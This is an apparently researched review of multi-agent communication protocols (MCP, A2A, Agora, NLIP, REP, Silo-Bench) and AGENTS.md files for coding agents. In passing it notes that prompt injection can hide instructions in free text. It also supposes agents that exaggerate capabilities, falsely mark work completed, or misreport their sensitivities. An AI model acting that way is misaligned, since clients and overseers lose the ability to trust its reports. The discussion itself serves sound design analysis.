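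MCP lets models recover from errors that a tool notices. If a date is in the wrong format or in the past, the server returns an explanation that the model can use to correct its request. The documentation's example gives the current date as 08/08/2025, which reads the same whether the day or the month comes first. One day later, the model would have had to guess which number was the month. The two copies of grok-3 missed their mismatch in the maze for the same reason.

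Some rules for using a tool appear only in its description. For example, if a shopping tool deletes baskets after 24 hours of inactivity, MCP's guidance is to include this in the description so that the model can see it. Two servers may also each offer a tool called "search". The guidance suggests adding a server identifier to each name so that the client can tell them apart, but the model still has to choose between them by reading their descriptions.

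### Returning the route

The planner sends the finished route as an artifact. Its card lists GeoJSON as a format it can use. GeoJSON is a separate standard for geographic data that puts longitude before latitude, so A2A doesn't need its own rule about coordinate order. Like FIPA's ontology field, the format name points to a separate document, but this document exists and many programs already support it. Few of the things agents discuss have a standard this widely used.

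The more agents a job passes through, the more chances there are to lose part of it. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent rewrites the request for the next and keeps the toll condition 95% of the time. The condition survives three handovers with probability 0.95³ = 0.86, and five with probability 0.77. It could be lost even if every message in the chain were valid. A2A can link related tasks, but each agent decides which messages to keep in a task's history, so the original wording may not be available later.

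Communication appears to remain a problem even when one developer controls the whole system. Pan and colleagues (2025), cited by Davidson and colleagues, studied popular multi-agent systems for mathematics and coding and identified poor communication and conflicting behaviour among agents as an important source of failure.

### The job sorted by layer

| Layer | Fixed by A2A | Fixed by MCP | Left open |
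|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Updates arrive in order; an agent tries each push notification at least once | After a broken connection, the client sends a new request | Whether a repeated request repeats the action |
| Message format | Roles, IDs, task states, timestamps | Fields of a tool call; type of each value | Fields inside a skill's structured input |
| Type of message | Separate operations to send a message, check a task or cancel it | Separate operations to list tools and call one | Whether a message asks, corrects or refuses |
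| Meaning of the content | Named data formats, such as GeoJSON | A place for descriptions, but not their wording | Units, place names, words such as "optimal" |
| Choice of action | Which states require the client to respond | The client calls and the server answers | Which agent or tool to use; when the work is good enough |

The gaps grow toward the bottom of the table, but even delivery has one. A designer could close it with a few more rules about repeated requests. Defining "optimal" for every possible service would be a different kind of task, because the right definition depends on what the customer wants.

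### From "working" to "TASK_STATE_WORKING"

In A2A 0.3, an agent reported an unfinished task as "working". In 1.0 it reports "TASK_STATE_WORKING", which means the same thing. The second part of Ghumare's guide, also published as the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*, attributes the change to a new master definition of all A2A's data, which developers can use to generate the formats for different kinds of connection. The same revision removed the "kind" label, which identified each object's type, so older programs may not even find the part of a message that contains the state.

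Suppose a company has upgraded half its agents and left the other half on A2A 0.3. An old client waits for "completed", but a new agent sends "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED". The client's code requires an exact match, so it keeps waiting. A language model would treat the two as equivalent, but ordinary code usually does this check.

The specification still uses some of the old names. In one example, an agent reports a new task as "submitted", the form from version 0.3. A sample error message lists "pending" among the valid states, although it is not one of the nine.

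A2A handles the mismatch by making versions visible:

1. The agent's card lists each of its addresses with the protocol version used there.
2. The client picks the first entry that it supports.
3. A 1.0 client includes its version number in every request. If the number is missing, the agent must assume 0.3.
4. The agent applies the rules of the requested version, or returns an error if it doesn't support that version.

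The assumption in the third step lets new agents recognise old clients that don't declare a version. But the specification's first worked example uses the 1.0 format and leaves out the version number, so a developer who copies it sends a 1.0 message that an agent must treat as an old one.

Declaring a version makes a failure easy to diagnose, but one side has to support both versions to prevent it. Suppose a share q of clients and the same share of agents have upgraded from version 0.3, and they meet at random. If each understands only its own version, they fail to understand each other with probability 2q(1 − q), which reaches 50% when half have upgraded. If upgraded agents also keep a 0.3 address, only new clients that meet old agents fail, and the figure at the halfway point falls to 25%. If new clients can also use 0.3, it falls to zero.

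Many of the official software kits (SDKs) for building A2A agents can do this. The Python kit supports both versions on all three kinds of connection. But A2A 1.0 was finalized on 12 March 2026 and the JavaScript kit's full 1.0 release came only on 22 July, so teams using different languages could not all upgrade together. Quarkus, a Java project, announced that the first test release of the Java kit for 1.0 deliberately dropped compatibility with 0.3. Vectara's *A2A Protocol* documents a commercial service that still returns 0.3 cards.

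A client that supports both versions and falls back to 0.3 automatically may lose features without anyone noticing. The specification therefore advises developers who need the latest features to request a specific version and turn off automatic fallback.

MCP's July 2026 revision made versions more explicit. Previously, client and server agreed on a version and a set of features at the start of a connection, and the server could issue a session number that the client had to repeat in later requests. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* notes that a request failed if it reached a machine that did not recognise the session. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), every request now includes the version and the client's features, so a server no longer has to remember what the two sides agreed. Clients can ask a server which versions it supports, and features marked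 for removal must remain for at least twelve months.

### What conformance tests can check

In a conformance test, the tester sends prepared requests and compares the replies with the published rules. For example, the tester can let a task finish and then try to cancel it, which should produce a particular error. The A2A project has an integration testing kit and now has SDKs for six languages.

Some checks also run while agents work. The 0.3 server software let an agent send a status update before the task it referred to. The 1.0 software rejects this, and Ghumare calls the stricter rules on message order the most common cause of breakage in real migrations. Developers had fallen into an informal habit that the old software allowed, and they discovered it when the new software enforced the written rule.

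Much of both specifications is optional. "MUST" marks a strict requirement, while "SHOULD" marks advice that a developer may ignore for a good reason. For example, an MCP server that has published a schema must return data that matches it, but the client is only advised to check this, so a client that never checks can still conform.

A test can also be too weak to reveal much. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* recommends sending a simple message to the agent's address and checking that the reply is in the expected format, not a web error page. The message uses "message/send", the operation's name before A2A 1.0. A 1.0 agent that doesn't recognise the name would return a correctly formatted error and pass.

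Two agents that both conform to A2A may still be unable to connect, because A2A allows three standard kinds of connection and doesn't require an agent to support all of them. A client that supports only one kind can't connect to a planner that supports only another. Developers therefore need to test real combinations of agents as well as check conformance. *The A2A 1.0 Milestone*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes running the same agent code in several compatibility scenarios.

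No general conformance test can establish that a route is optimal. A customer could write its own test, comparing the planner's routes with known good ones and checking them for tolls. That test would measure the quality of the service, which A2A does not define.

### What a signed card proves

A publisher can digitally sign an Agent Card. It first puts the card into a standard form, so that spacing and field order make no difference, and then signs the result with a private key. The client puts the card it received into the same form and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone without the private key has changed the card, for example from "avoid tolls" to "prefer tolls".

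The signature proves that whoever holds the private key signed this exact text. To know who that is, the client needs a reliable way to link the key to a company. A card may include the address of the public key used to check its signature, so an impostor could sign a false card, direct clients to the impostor's own key, and pass the check. Clients can avoid this by using a list of keys they already trust.

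Even a trusted signature doesn't show that the card is accurate. A company can sign a card claiming that its planner uses live traffic data when the data is a month old. It can also replace the model behind the planner without changing the card. According to AG2's *Card signing*, the framework can check every card a client takes in, including saved copies. These checks establish only where the text came from.

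In a competitive market, companies have a reason to exaggerate what their agents can do. Ghumare notes that other agents read the skills section when deciding where to send work, and compares its sample requests to product copy. In cheap-talk terms, a claim that an agent is good at route planning is not self-signalling, because a company with a bad planner also wants clients to believe it.

Suppose that 60% of available planners can do the job. All of them claim that they can, and so does a share f of the others. The probability that a planner making the claim is able to do the job is

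0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4f).

If every incapable planner makes the claim, f is 1 and the probability stays at 60%, so the card adds no information. If only a quarter do, the probability rises to 86%. A signature can lower f only indirectly. It might discourage false claims, because a publisher cannot easily deny a claim it has signed and customers can remember who misled them.

Vague claims are harder to punish than false ones. A customer can show that a route planner ignored a toll, but whether the planner is "optimal" or "advanced" is open to dispute. MCP has a similar weakness, since it requires clients to treat a tool's annotations (optional labels that describe its behaviour) as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

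### Adoption and governance

The projects report rapid growth. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) claims backing from more than 150 organisations and production use in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms. It lists built-in support from Google Cloud, Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million SDK downloads a month, four times as many as at the start of the year.

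These figures come from organisations that want the standards to succeed, and they don't measure use directly. A company can back a protocol without running it, and automated systems may download the same software many times a day. Neither figure shows how many tasks agents from different companies complete together, which would be the best measure of interoperability.

There is less evidence from outside the projects, but it is more concrete. Vectara's documentation shows that at least one company had built the older version of A2A into its product. PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* reports on an industry with enough MCP servers for the July revision to cause real work. Both point to actual use, but two sources are too few to estimate its scale.

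Both protocols now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, under the Linux Foundation. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, with Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow as founding members. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A that August, which removed one rival standard. A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026. The foundation also hosts AGENTS.md, a format for written instructions to coding agents. Shared ownership makes it harder for one company to change a protocol for its own benefit.

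Public standards bodies have also become involved. The US standards agency NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. A World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) community group has worked on agent protocols since 2025, though reports from such groups are not W3C standards. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) wrote several standards that A2A uses, including those for signatures and web caching. Developers have submitted drafts that build on A2A to the IETF, but anyone can submit a draft, and it has no formal standing unless the IETF adopts it.

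### Can a protocol foresee every situation?

Davidson and colleagues consider fixed protocols such as MCP and A2A inadequate for agents in the open world because new agents and systems appear too quickly for a protocol to cover every situation.

Both protocols use extensions to add rules without changing the core. In A2A's example, a user asks for restaurants "near me". The core protocol delivers the request but not the user's location. A geolocation extension adds the latitude and longitude in named fields, so the receiving agent doesn't have to guess. MCP moved its support for long-running tasks from the core to an extension in July 2026. PPC Land reports that MCP extensions now have their own version cycle and a formal route from experimental to official status.

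Extensions help only after someone has noticed a need and written the rules, and only when both agents support the same extension. If 30% of agents support an extension, independently of one another, only 9% of random pairs can use it. An A2A agent that doesn't support the requested version of an optional extension should continue the exchange without it, so a client that asked for sources in a particular format may get an answer without them.

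A more convincing reply is that neither MCP nor A2A tries to foresee everything. Both provide a fixed structure for free text, so two agents can discuss a problem that no designer imagined. The maze experiment also had a minimal structure, with rules about moves and a set closing phrase. Its results are evidence that agents need skill at conversation, but not that they would do better without any structure. The objection is strong against a protocol that tries to define all meaning in advance, as FIPA did, and much weaker against MCP and A2A.

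### Can anyone enforce a protocol across owners?

Davidson and colleagues also object that nobody can enforce even a good protocol on agents with different owners. Message formats may not need enforcement, because a client that sends malformed requests gets errors and no route, which gives its owner a reason to fix it. A planner that clients cannot understand loses business, so its owner has a similar reason. The parties want to use the same format and mostly don't care which one, as in the experiments where a public suggestion was nearly enough for players to coordinate. SDKs also help, because they give developers the standard behaviour without extra work.

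Market pressure works more slowly when switching is expensive. Vectara had customers to serve while A2A moved to 1.0, and a company in that position may reasonably keep an old version that works. Large platforms can speed up the switch by supporting only the new version, but smaller companies then bear much of the cost.

Refusing to deal with rule-breakers also depends on being able to detect violations. MCP requires servers to control access properly and limit how often clients call their tools, but a client cannot easily see whether a server does this, and skipping these safeguards saves the server's owner money. Customers may not push for compliance until after an accident, so these rules probably need to be backed by audits or contracts.

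The companies' interests diverge most over the quality of the work. If the planner is paid by the job, it gains from accepting requests it can barely handle and marking them as completed. If the delivery company notices the tolls, it can stop using the planner. It can also demand its money back, but the two companies need to have agreed beforehand on what counts as a failure, because A2A's "completed" status records only the planner's own judgment.

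## Protocols designed to do more than deliver messages

Most of the 18 agent protocols analyzed in *Beyond Message Passing* handle transport and message formats well but offer little support for asking clarifying questions or checking that both sides mean the same thing. The paper gives the example of a customer who asks a human travel agent for a flight to Springfield. The travel agent will probably ask which one, because several American states have a town of that name. Developers of AI agents instead put this work into prompts and custom code, which agents from other companies don't share. A few designers have tried to make the protocol itself handle more of this work.

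### Agora: agents that write their own protocols

*A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) proposes that agents write their own protocols when they need them. In the proposed system, Agora, two agents begin in natural language. If the same kind of request keeps coming up, they agree on a format, record it in a "protocol document" and write ordinary code to handle later requests.

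In the first demonstration, Alice runs on Llama-3-405B and manages bookings for guided tours of London. Bob runs on GPT-4o and provides weather forecasts. Their exchange develops as follows:

1. Alice asks in English for the London forecast for 27 September 2024. Bob's model looks it up and replies in English that it will be rainy and 11 °C, with 12 mm of precipitation.
2. After more requests of this kind, Alice checks whether Bob already supports a suitable protocol and finds none. She proposes that requests contain a date and a location, and that replies contain the temperature, precipitation and weather condition.
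3. Bob adds details that her proposal left open. Dates take the form YYYY-MM-DD, temperatures are in Celsius, precipitation is in millimetres, and the condition must be "sunny", "cloudy", "rainy" or "snowy". Alice agrees.
4. Each agent writes a program for its own side of the exchange.
5. Alice's program sends the date and location in the agreed format, along with the document's hash. Bob's program replies, and neither agent needs to call its model.

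A hash is a short code computed from a text, and changing even one letter of the text changes the code. If Bob doesn't have the document, he can download it from an address Alice supplies and check that the hash matches. No central body has to assign names to documents, and agents that have never met can use a document others wrote.

The hash also removes the main danger in the date example, where a new rule did harm because adopters couldn't recognise each other. An Agora agent declares its rule with every message. A partner that can't use the rule rejects the message, and the two can go back to English.

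A matching hash shows only that both agents have the same text. Each agent still writes its own program from that text, and the programs may differ wherever the text is vague. Bob's additions specified the date order and the units, but the document still allows any string as a location. Alice's request gives "London, UK", while the document's example gives "New York" without a country. The document also doesn't define a reply for an unknown place or for a date too far ahead to forecast.

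### The trade-off between versatility, efficiency and portability

Marro and colleagues designed Agora around what they call the Agent Communication Trilemma. They argue that no single format can be versatile (able to carry many kinds of message), efficient (light on computing resources) and portable (easy for developers to support). Open Banking, a standard for exchanging bank data, is fairly easy to support but covers only banking. Agents that use ontologies can describe almost anything, but developers must program them to handle each ontology. Natural language covers almost anything and takes little programming, but it is inefficient because a model has to process every message.

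These categories are somewhat loose. The paper first presents RDF, a data format used with ontologies, as versatile but hard to support, and later lists it as the portable option. The trade-off still seems to hold for any one format. Agora avoids it by switching formats, using code for frequent requests and natural language for rare ones, so it can save money only if enough requests recur.

In the weather demonstration, negotiating the protocol and writing both programs cost $0.043, while an exchange in natural language cost $0.020 on average. The agents therefore recover the setup cost by the third exchange.

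In a larger demonstration, 85 assistants sent 1,000 requests to 15 servers that offered services such as taxis, hotel rooms and food delivery. The network cost $36.23 to run in natural language and $7.67 with Agora. Natural-language messages still made up 54% of Agora's cost. Checking whether existing protocols suited a task made up 22%, more than three times the 6% spent on negotiating new ones, and writing programs made up 17%.

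The conditions suited Agora because a few assistants sent a large share of the requests, so many requests recurred, and because each task needed only one round of communication. Marro and colleagues describe the network as self-organising, but they had set up the connections between agents by hand. The agents worked out what to send over them.

Agents in different parts of the network sometimes wrote similar protocols independently. When two agents preferred different ones, the sender chose which to use. This breaks the tie like the rule that the original caller rings back after a dropped call.

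### Did Agora reduce miscoordination?

The demonstrations measured cost, so they can't settle this question. Eight of the 1,000 requests failed because Google's service for the Gemini model didn't respond, and requests in the natural-language network failed this way at about the same rate. The paper doesn't report how many of the other requests got correct answers.

Moving from conversation to code may change the pattern of errors more than their number. If a model misreads 2% of requests, 1,000 requests produce about 20 scattered errors. If 50 programs instead handle 20 requests each, and 2% of the programs contain a misreading, the expected number of errors is still 20, but they all come from one faulty program. A single good test could find the fault, and fixing it would remove all 20 errors. Without that test, the errors may continue for longer, because there is no model reading the messages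 that might notice a problem.

Later researchers have treated Agora as one of the main agent protocols. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) analyses it alongside MCP, A2A and ANP.

### NLIP: a standard envelope for natural language

Unlike Agora, which moves frequent exchanges out of natural language, the Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP) keeps them in it. Ecma International, which publishes the JavaScript standard, released NLIP on 10 December 2025 as five standards and a technical report. Ecma International (2025) calls it an "envelope protocol", because it standardises the wrapper around a message and leaves most of the content to the agents.

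The designers of the Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP) wanted to replace the many apps people need for different services. *An Overview of the Natural Language Interaction Protocol* (Aiyagari, Babu and colleagues, 2025) describes an academic who has to install a new app for each city's trains and each conference. With NLIP, a single app could deal with all these services in ordinary language.

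The core standard, Ecma International's *Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP)* (2025), requires every message to have format, subformat and content fields. The request "Route Mountain View to SFO, avoid tolls" would have the format "text" and the subformat "English". Other formats cover structured data, binary files and locations. A "token" format carries codes that identify a conversation or a user, and the receiver must return these codes unchanged.

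Every agent that conforms to NLIP must accept English text. This is a more useful minimum than FIPA's, which required agents to support only the "not-understood" message. But NLIP has no equivalent of FIPA's other message types. It reserves one label, "control", for messages about matters such as an agent's policies or settings. The receiver has to work out whether any other message is a request, an offer or a refusal.

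The standard leaves much open, including part of its location format. A location can be a text description or a GPS position, but the definition doesn't specify whether latitude or longitude comes first. Two agents could both follow the definition and still repeat the row-and-column mistake from the maze.

The standard also contains a clause left over from an earlier draft. It refers to a control field "set to true", as in the version Aiyagari and colleagues described, but the published field contains text. A language model would probably understand what the clause means, but a programmer who follows it literally could produce messages that other agents misclassify.

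### Translation and reading back

Ecma International's slide deck *Natural Language Interaction Protocol* (2026) explains why the NLIP standard specifies so little. Most protocols require both sides to use the same data structure. With NLIP, one agent can write "I am running on port 8000 locally", and the receiver's model can turn this into whatever structure its own software uses. One receiver might store the host and port separately, while another stores them as a single address.

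This could avoid some of the trouble caused by renaming A2A's task states. But a model has to interpret every message, an expense Agora is designed to avoid, and each translation can go wrong.

In the slides' example of such an error, agent B tells a registrar that it is idempotent, meaning that repeating a request to it has the same effect as sending the request once, but the registrar's model records the opposite. The registrar then tells B what it has recorded, B corrects it, and the registrar updates the record. The mistake would have been fairly harmless, since other agents would only have avoided repeating requests that were safe to repeat. The reverse mistake could lead an agent to repeat a booking and order two vans.

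Reading back is a form of grounding, and it works only if the receiver restates its interpretation. If the registrar had repeated B's words, B would have confirmed them and the wrong record would have remained. Similarly, an agent that receives the date 030405 should reply with its reading, such as "3 April 2005", because repeating the digits wouldn't show how it interpreted them.

NLIP requires agents to answer an initial request, return tokens and follow certain rules for control messages and large files, but not to read messages back. Agents decide for themselves when to check their understanding. The standard could require them to restate any instruction that could cause serious problems if misread. This would slow down some exchanges, but less than fully confirming every message.

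Free text also lets attackers hide instructions for the receiver's model, an attack called prompt injection. NLIP's separate security standard includes requirements for preventing it.

### The Ripple Effect Protocol: saying what would change a decision

Agents can understand each other's messages and still choose actions that fit together badly. The Ripple Effect Protocol (REP) is designed to improve those choices. Chopra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Ripple Effect Protocol* that A2A and Agora help agents exchange messages but give them no structured way to share how flexible their decisions are. An agent using REP sends its decision together with "sensitivities", which describe how that decision would change if conditions changed.

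In their supply-chain example, an agent orders 120 units and adds that it would order 15 more if demand rose by 10%. Suppose this agent is a shop, and in the next round it orders 135. Its wholesaler sees orders rise by 15/120 = 12.5%. Without the shop's statement of how its order depends on demand, the wholesaler can't tell how much of the rise came from customers and how much is extra stock the shop wants as a precaution.

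If the wholesaler takes 12.5% as the rise in demand and adds a similar precaution, its own orders rise by 12.5 × 1.25 = 15.6%. The distributor's orders then rise by 19.5% and the manufacturer's output by 24.4%, even though customers are buying only 10% more. Economists call this growth along a supply chain the bullwhip effect. If the wholesaler knows the sensitivity, it can work out that 15 extra units correspond to a 10% rise in demand, and plan for that.

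However, a single order may have more than one possible cause. The agent in the example also states that it would order 5 fewer units if its supplier's capacity improved. An order of 130 could then mean that demand rose by 10% and capacity improved (120 + 15 − 5), or that demand alone rose by about 7%. REP therefore also allows explanations in words, such as a note that a spike in demand seems temporary.

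### How REP combines the sensitivities

REP uses the sensitivities to update shared planning figures, such as a target inventory or a proposed price. The numerical version applies the rule

new value = old value − ηg,

where g combines the neighbours' sensitivities and η sets the size of the step. Suppose that a group is planning a cinema trip and the proposed price is $12. Three neighbours report that each extra dollar would reduce their satisfaction by 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 points. The average is 0.4, so with η = 5 the proposal falls to 12 − 5 × 0.4 = $10. In the text version, a language model reads the neighbours' explanations and decides on the change.

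If the whole group must agree on one value, REP takes the median of the agents' proposals. For proposals of $8, $9, $10, $11 and $40, the median is $10, whereas the $40 proposal raises the mean to $15.60.

REP specifies more of how agents choose actions than A2A does, but developers still have to choose the planning figures and write prompts for each kind of task. The agents must also mean the same thing by "demand" and "capacity". If a shop counts orders and a wholesaler counts deliveries, they could exchange valid sensitivities and still misread them.

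### Results against the "A2A" baseline

Chopra, Sharma and colleagues compared REP with a baseline they call A2A, in which agents send their decisions and a free-form explanation. Both systems delivered messages the same way. The real A2A protocol could also carry REP's messages, so the experiments compare two styles of message and don't show a weakness in A2A's own rules.

In the Beer Game, a standard supply-chain exercise, customer demand doubled in the fourth of 20 rounds. The total cost was $7,300 with the baseline and $4,251 with REP, 42% less. The chain settled within 3–4 rounds with REP but took more than 10 with the baseline. The total cost with the numerical version of REP was $4,680, so numbers alone produced most of the saving and explanations in words added a little more.

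In the cinema task, 20 agents had to agree on a time and price. Under REP, 70–75% of them agreed, even when each could talk to only some of the others. Under the baseline, agreement never exceeded 35%. The cause of this difference isn't entirely clear. The paper states that both systems used the same median rule for reaching consensus, but its description of this task suggests that the baseline had no way to align the whole group. If the baseline lacked the median rule, that rule may explain much of the gain.

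The third task, Fishbanks, gave 12 fishing companies a reason to overfish. With REP, the sustainability score was 25% higher and stayed above the critical level for two seasons longer. The companies also avoided the 2.5% loss they made under the baseline. The fish stock still declined in the end. The paper's headline claim of a 41–100% improvement fits the other two tasks but not this one.

Fishbanks is also where the sensitivities are hardest to trust. As in Charness's Prisoner's Dilemma, a company gains if others believe its promise of restraint, even if it then sends out every boat. The agents in Fishbanks did better than the people in Charness's experiment, perhaps because they all ran on Claude 3 Haiku, an early 2024 model, and had no owner's profits to protect. The researchers assumed the agents were honest and cooperative, ran only three to five trials per setting, and left agents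 that misreport their sensitivities to future work.

### Silo-Bench: one task, three channels

REP changed what the agents sent but kept the channel the same. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead varied the channel, giving agents the same tasks and letting them decide what to send. Depending on the channel, agents sent direct messages to recipients they chose, broadcast every message to the whole team, or wrote and read files in a common store.

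There were 30 tasks at three levels of difficulty, and each agent held an equal share of the data. One easy task was to find the largest number any agent held. One intermediate task was to compute running totals, which mainly required agents to talk to their neighbours. One hard task was to sort all the numbers. Teams had between 2 and 100 agents, all running on the same model. The table shows the average percentage of agents that submitted the right answer.

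| Channel | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct messages | 38.9 | 20.3 | 10.5 |
| Broadcast | 40.4 | 14.4 | 4.5 |
| Shared files | 31.5 | 16.0 | 9.5 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 did best with broadcasts, while the other two models did best with direct messages. Liu and colleagues suggest that this depends on whether a model is better at choosing recipients or at filtering out irrelevant messages. Shared files beat broadcasts for two of the three models, although the researchers conclude that shared files consistently did worse. DeepSeek scored only 1.5 points higher with broadcasts than with direct messages, and the researchers ran each configuration once, so that ranking could easily change in a repeat.

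The channel mattered much less than the difficulty of the task or the size of the team. DeepSeek's success rate differed by 9 points between the best and worst channels. It fell from 62% on easy tasks to 12% on hard ones, and from 61% with two agents to 18% with 100.

The channels differed more on individual tasks than on average. When DeepSeek agents counted how often a word appeared, broadcasts gave 100% success and direct messages 52%. When they had to divide up work evenly, shared files gave 63%, broadcasts 32% and direct messages 3%. Each of these figures comes from only six runs, one for each team size, but they suggest that designers should choose a channel to suit the task and model.

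### The cost of dividing the data

Like Sun and colleagues, who measured the collaboration tax, Liu and colleagues compared each team with a single agent that had all the data. Their relative coordination cost expresses the loss as a proportion:

1 − (team's success rate)/(single agent's success rate).

On hard tasks with the data for two agents, a single copy of GPT-OSS-120B succeeded 80% of the time and a pair succeeded 41% of the time, a relative loss of about half (1 − 41/80 = 0.49). With the data for 50 agents, the single agent succeeded 27% of the time and the team of 50 never succeeded.

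Larger teams also had more data, which explains part of their decline. On easy tasks, a single agent's success rate fell from 97% with a two-agent team's data to 20% with a 100-agent team's data. Coordination can't have caused that drop, because the agent worked alone. The fairest measure of coordination's effect is the gap between a team and a single agent with the same data, which is still large for most team sizes.

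### Why teams with the right information still failed

Liu and colleagues examined the logs of 301 runs, about half of which succeeded. They found three kinds of failure, and some runs had more than one:

- In 37% of runs, an agent submitted an answer before it had enough information. One agent in a team of 100 answered after contacting only 28 others and submitted 208 when the correct answer was 114.
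- In 30%, the agents submitted different answers. One team of 100 produced 12 different answers, although 86 of its members agreed on 146.
- In 29%, an agent received all the data and still calculated the wrong answer, for example 619 when the correct answer was 620.

The researchers argue that agents communicate competently but fail to combine what they learn. The third kind of failure supports this directly, since the logs show that all the data had arrived. In the first and most common kind, however, the agents didn't have enough information and failed to realise it.

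Missing data also affects some calculations much more than others. An agent that has heard from half its team will still find the largest number about half the time. A checksum combines every number, so a single missing or repeated number usually changes the result. Both tasks need one piece of information from every agent, but DeepSeek found the largest number 93% of the time and computed the checksum correctly only 6% of the time.

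The rules for submitting made early answers more damaging. Once an agent submits, it receives no messages and takes no further part, so nobody can ask it for missing data or correct its answer. Even if each agent rarely submits too early, a large team can easily include one that does. If each agent independently waits long enough with probability 0.99, the probability that all of them do is 0.98 for a pair but only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 for a team of 100.

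Agents often organised themselves. When looking for the largest number, a team of 20 sent nearly all its messages to Agent 0, although nobody had appointed a leader. The lowest-numbered agent is an obvious choice, and the instructions for some tasks hinted that a coordinator might be useful. On hard tasks, however, teams with a leader did worse than those without one, probably because the leader couldn't process everything it received.

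Better reasoning would be the most direct remedy for the calculation errors, and models newer than these three may already make fewer of them. A written rule could do more to prevent early submission by requiring each agent to list whose data it has received and forbidding it to submit until the list is complete. Ordinary software could enforce this rule, since checking the list doesn't require understanding the task. Liu and colleagues recommend turning the checkpoints seen in successful runs into formal rules, but they did not test such a rule.

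## Written project rules for coding agents

People who work on the same software project share conventions about how to name things, what to test, where new code belongs and who works on what. Many of these are unwritten. A new colleague learns them by watching the others, reading past changes to the code and taking corrections. A coding agent usually starts each job without that experience, so developers have begun to write the conventions down for it.

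### AGENTS.md

AGENTS.md is an open format for written project instructions to coding agents. Developers put an ordinary text file in the repository, and agents read it before they start work. More than 60,000 open-source projects use the format, according to its website. Developers typically list the commands for building and testing the program, the preferred code style, and "anything you'd tell a new teammate".

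The format specifies much less than MCP or A2A. It has no required fields, and its main rules are about precedence. If a repository contains several of these files, the one nearest to the code being edited overrides the others, and a direct instruction from the user overrides them all.

A team that maintains a route planner might write:

```
- Run `pytest tests/routes` after any change to the route code.
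- Distances are in metres. Put the unit in the name, as in `distance_m`.
- Leave `export.py` alone in the last week of the month.
  The accounts team uses it then.
```

A person who joined this invented team would probably learn the last rule within a couple of months, after noticing that nobody edits the file near the end of the month. An agent could discover it only by searching the dates of past changes for a pattern it had no reason to expect.

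### Do the files help?

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same coding tasks with and without such a file. Each task was to fix a bug or add a feature that a project's developers had already dealt with, and the researchers used hidden tests to check whether the agent's version worked. One set had 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known repositories whose developers had written their own files. The other had 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, an established benchmark drawn from popular repositories without such files. For both sets, the researchers also had models generate files, using the command each agent's maker recommends.

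The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average. Model-written files lowered it by 2% on the same tasks and by 0.5% on SWE-bench Lite. Any of these changes could be due to chance, but the developers' files did significantly better than the model-written ones.

Both kinds of file made the work more expensive. The table shows the average cost per task on the 138 tasks, with the average number of steps in brackets. A step is one action, such as running a command or editing a file.

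| Agent and model | No file | Model-written file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | $1.15 (40.7) | $1.33 (46.5) | $1.30 (45.3) |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | $0.38 (12.1) | $0.57 (13.1) | $0.54 (13.6) |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | $0.18 (40.6) | $0.20 (46.9) | $0.19 (46.6) |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | $0.13 (31.5) | $0.15 (34.2) | $0.15 (32.8) |

Averaged over the four agents, the cost rose by 23% with a model-written file and by 19% with the developers' file.

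The agents spent more partly because they followed the instructions in the files. They ran more tests and read more of the code. They used uv, a tool for installing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Overviews of the repository, which most of the files included, did not help agents reach the relevant code sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore advise developers to write down only what the existing documentation leaves out, such as unusual conventions.

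However, a success rate is a poor measure of most conventions. The researchers wanted their new tests to accept any solution that resolves the task, so an agent could ignore every naming rule in the file and still pass. A rule that requires names like `distance_m` mainly helps whoever changes the code next.

### Why the studies disagree

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got a more favourable result in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*. They had Codex redo 124 small changes from 10 repositories. With an AGENTS.md file present, the median time per task fell from 99 to 70 seconds, and the median amount of text Codex produced fell by 17%.

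Part of the disagreement comes from what each team measured. Lulla and colleagues did not test whether the changes were correct. They found savings in the agent's output, which is a small part of what a model processes. The average run without a file took in about 353,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and produced fewer than 6,000. The median input rose slightly when the file was present. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) cites a finding that AGENTS.md cut "generation costs" by about 20%. That figure matches the average fall in output that Lulla and colleagues found, so it should not be read as a saving in total cost.

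The choice of measure can't fully explain the difference between the two studies' results, because Codex also took slightly more steps with a file in the tests by Gloaguen and colleagues. The tasks and files differed too. Lulla and colleagues used tasks that changed at most 100 lines, and kept only repositories whose files described the project, its structure and its conventions. A good description may save a larger share of the work when the job is small.

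*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested two agents on tasks from three repositories. Claude Code passed 55.6% of its runs with the full context file in its instructions and 53.3% without it. Codex passed 56.9% with the file and 58.8% without it. But the study had only 17 tasks, so it can't rule out a useful gain. Khatri calculates that a study of this size would miss even a 30-point improvement 43% of the time.

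Khatri also examined the runs that nearly passed, and concluded that the agents lacked engineering skill rather than knowledge of the repository. In one run, the program had to renew its login credentials in advance, but the agent wrote code that tried again after a failure. Khatri considers this a poor design choice. Renewing in advance might also be a convention that the project's regular developers took for granted and that one more sentence could have conveyed.

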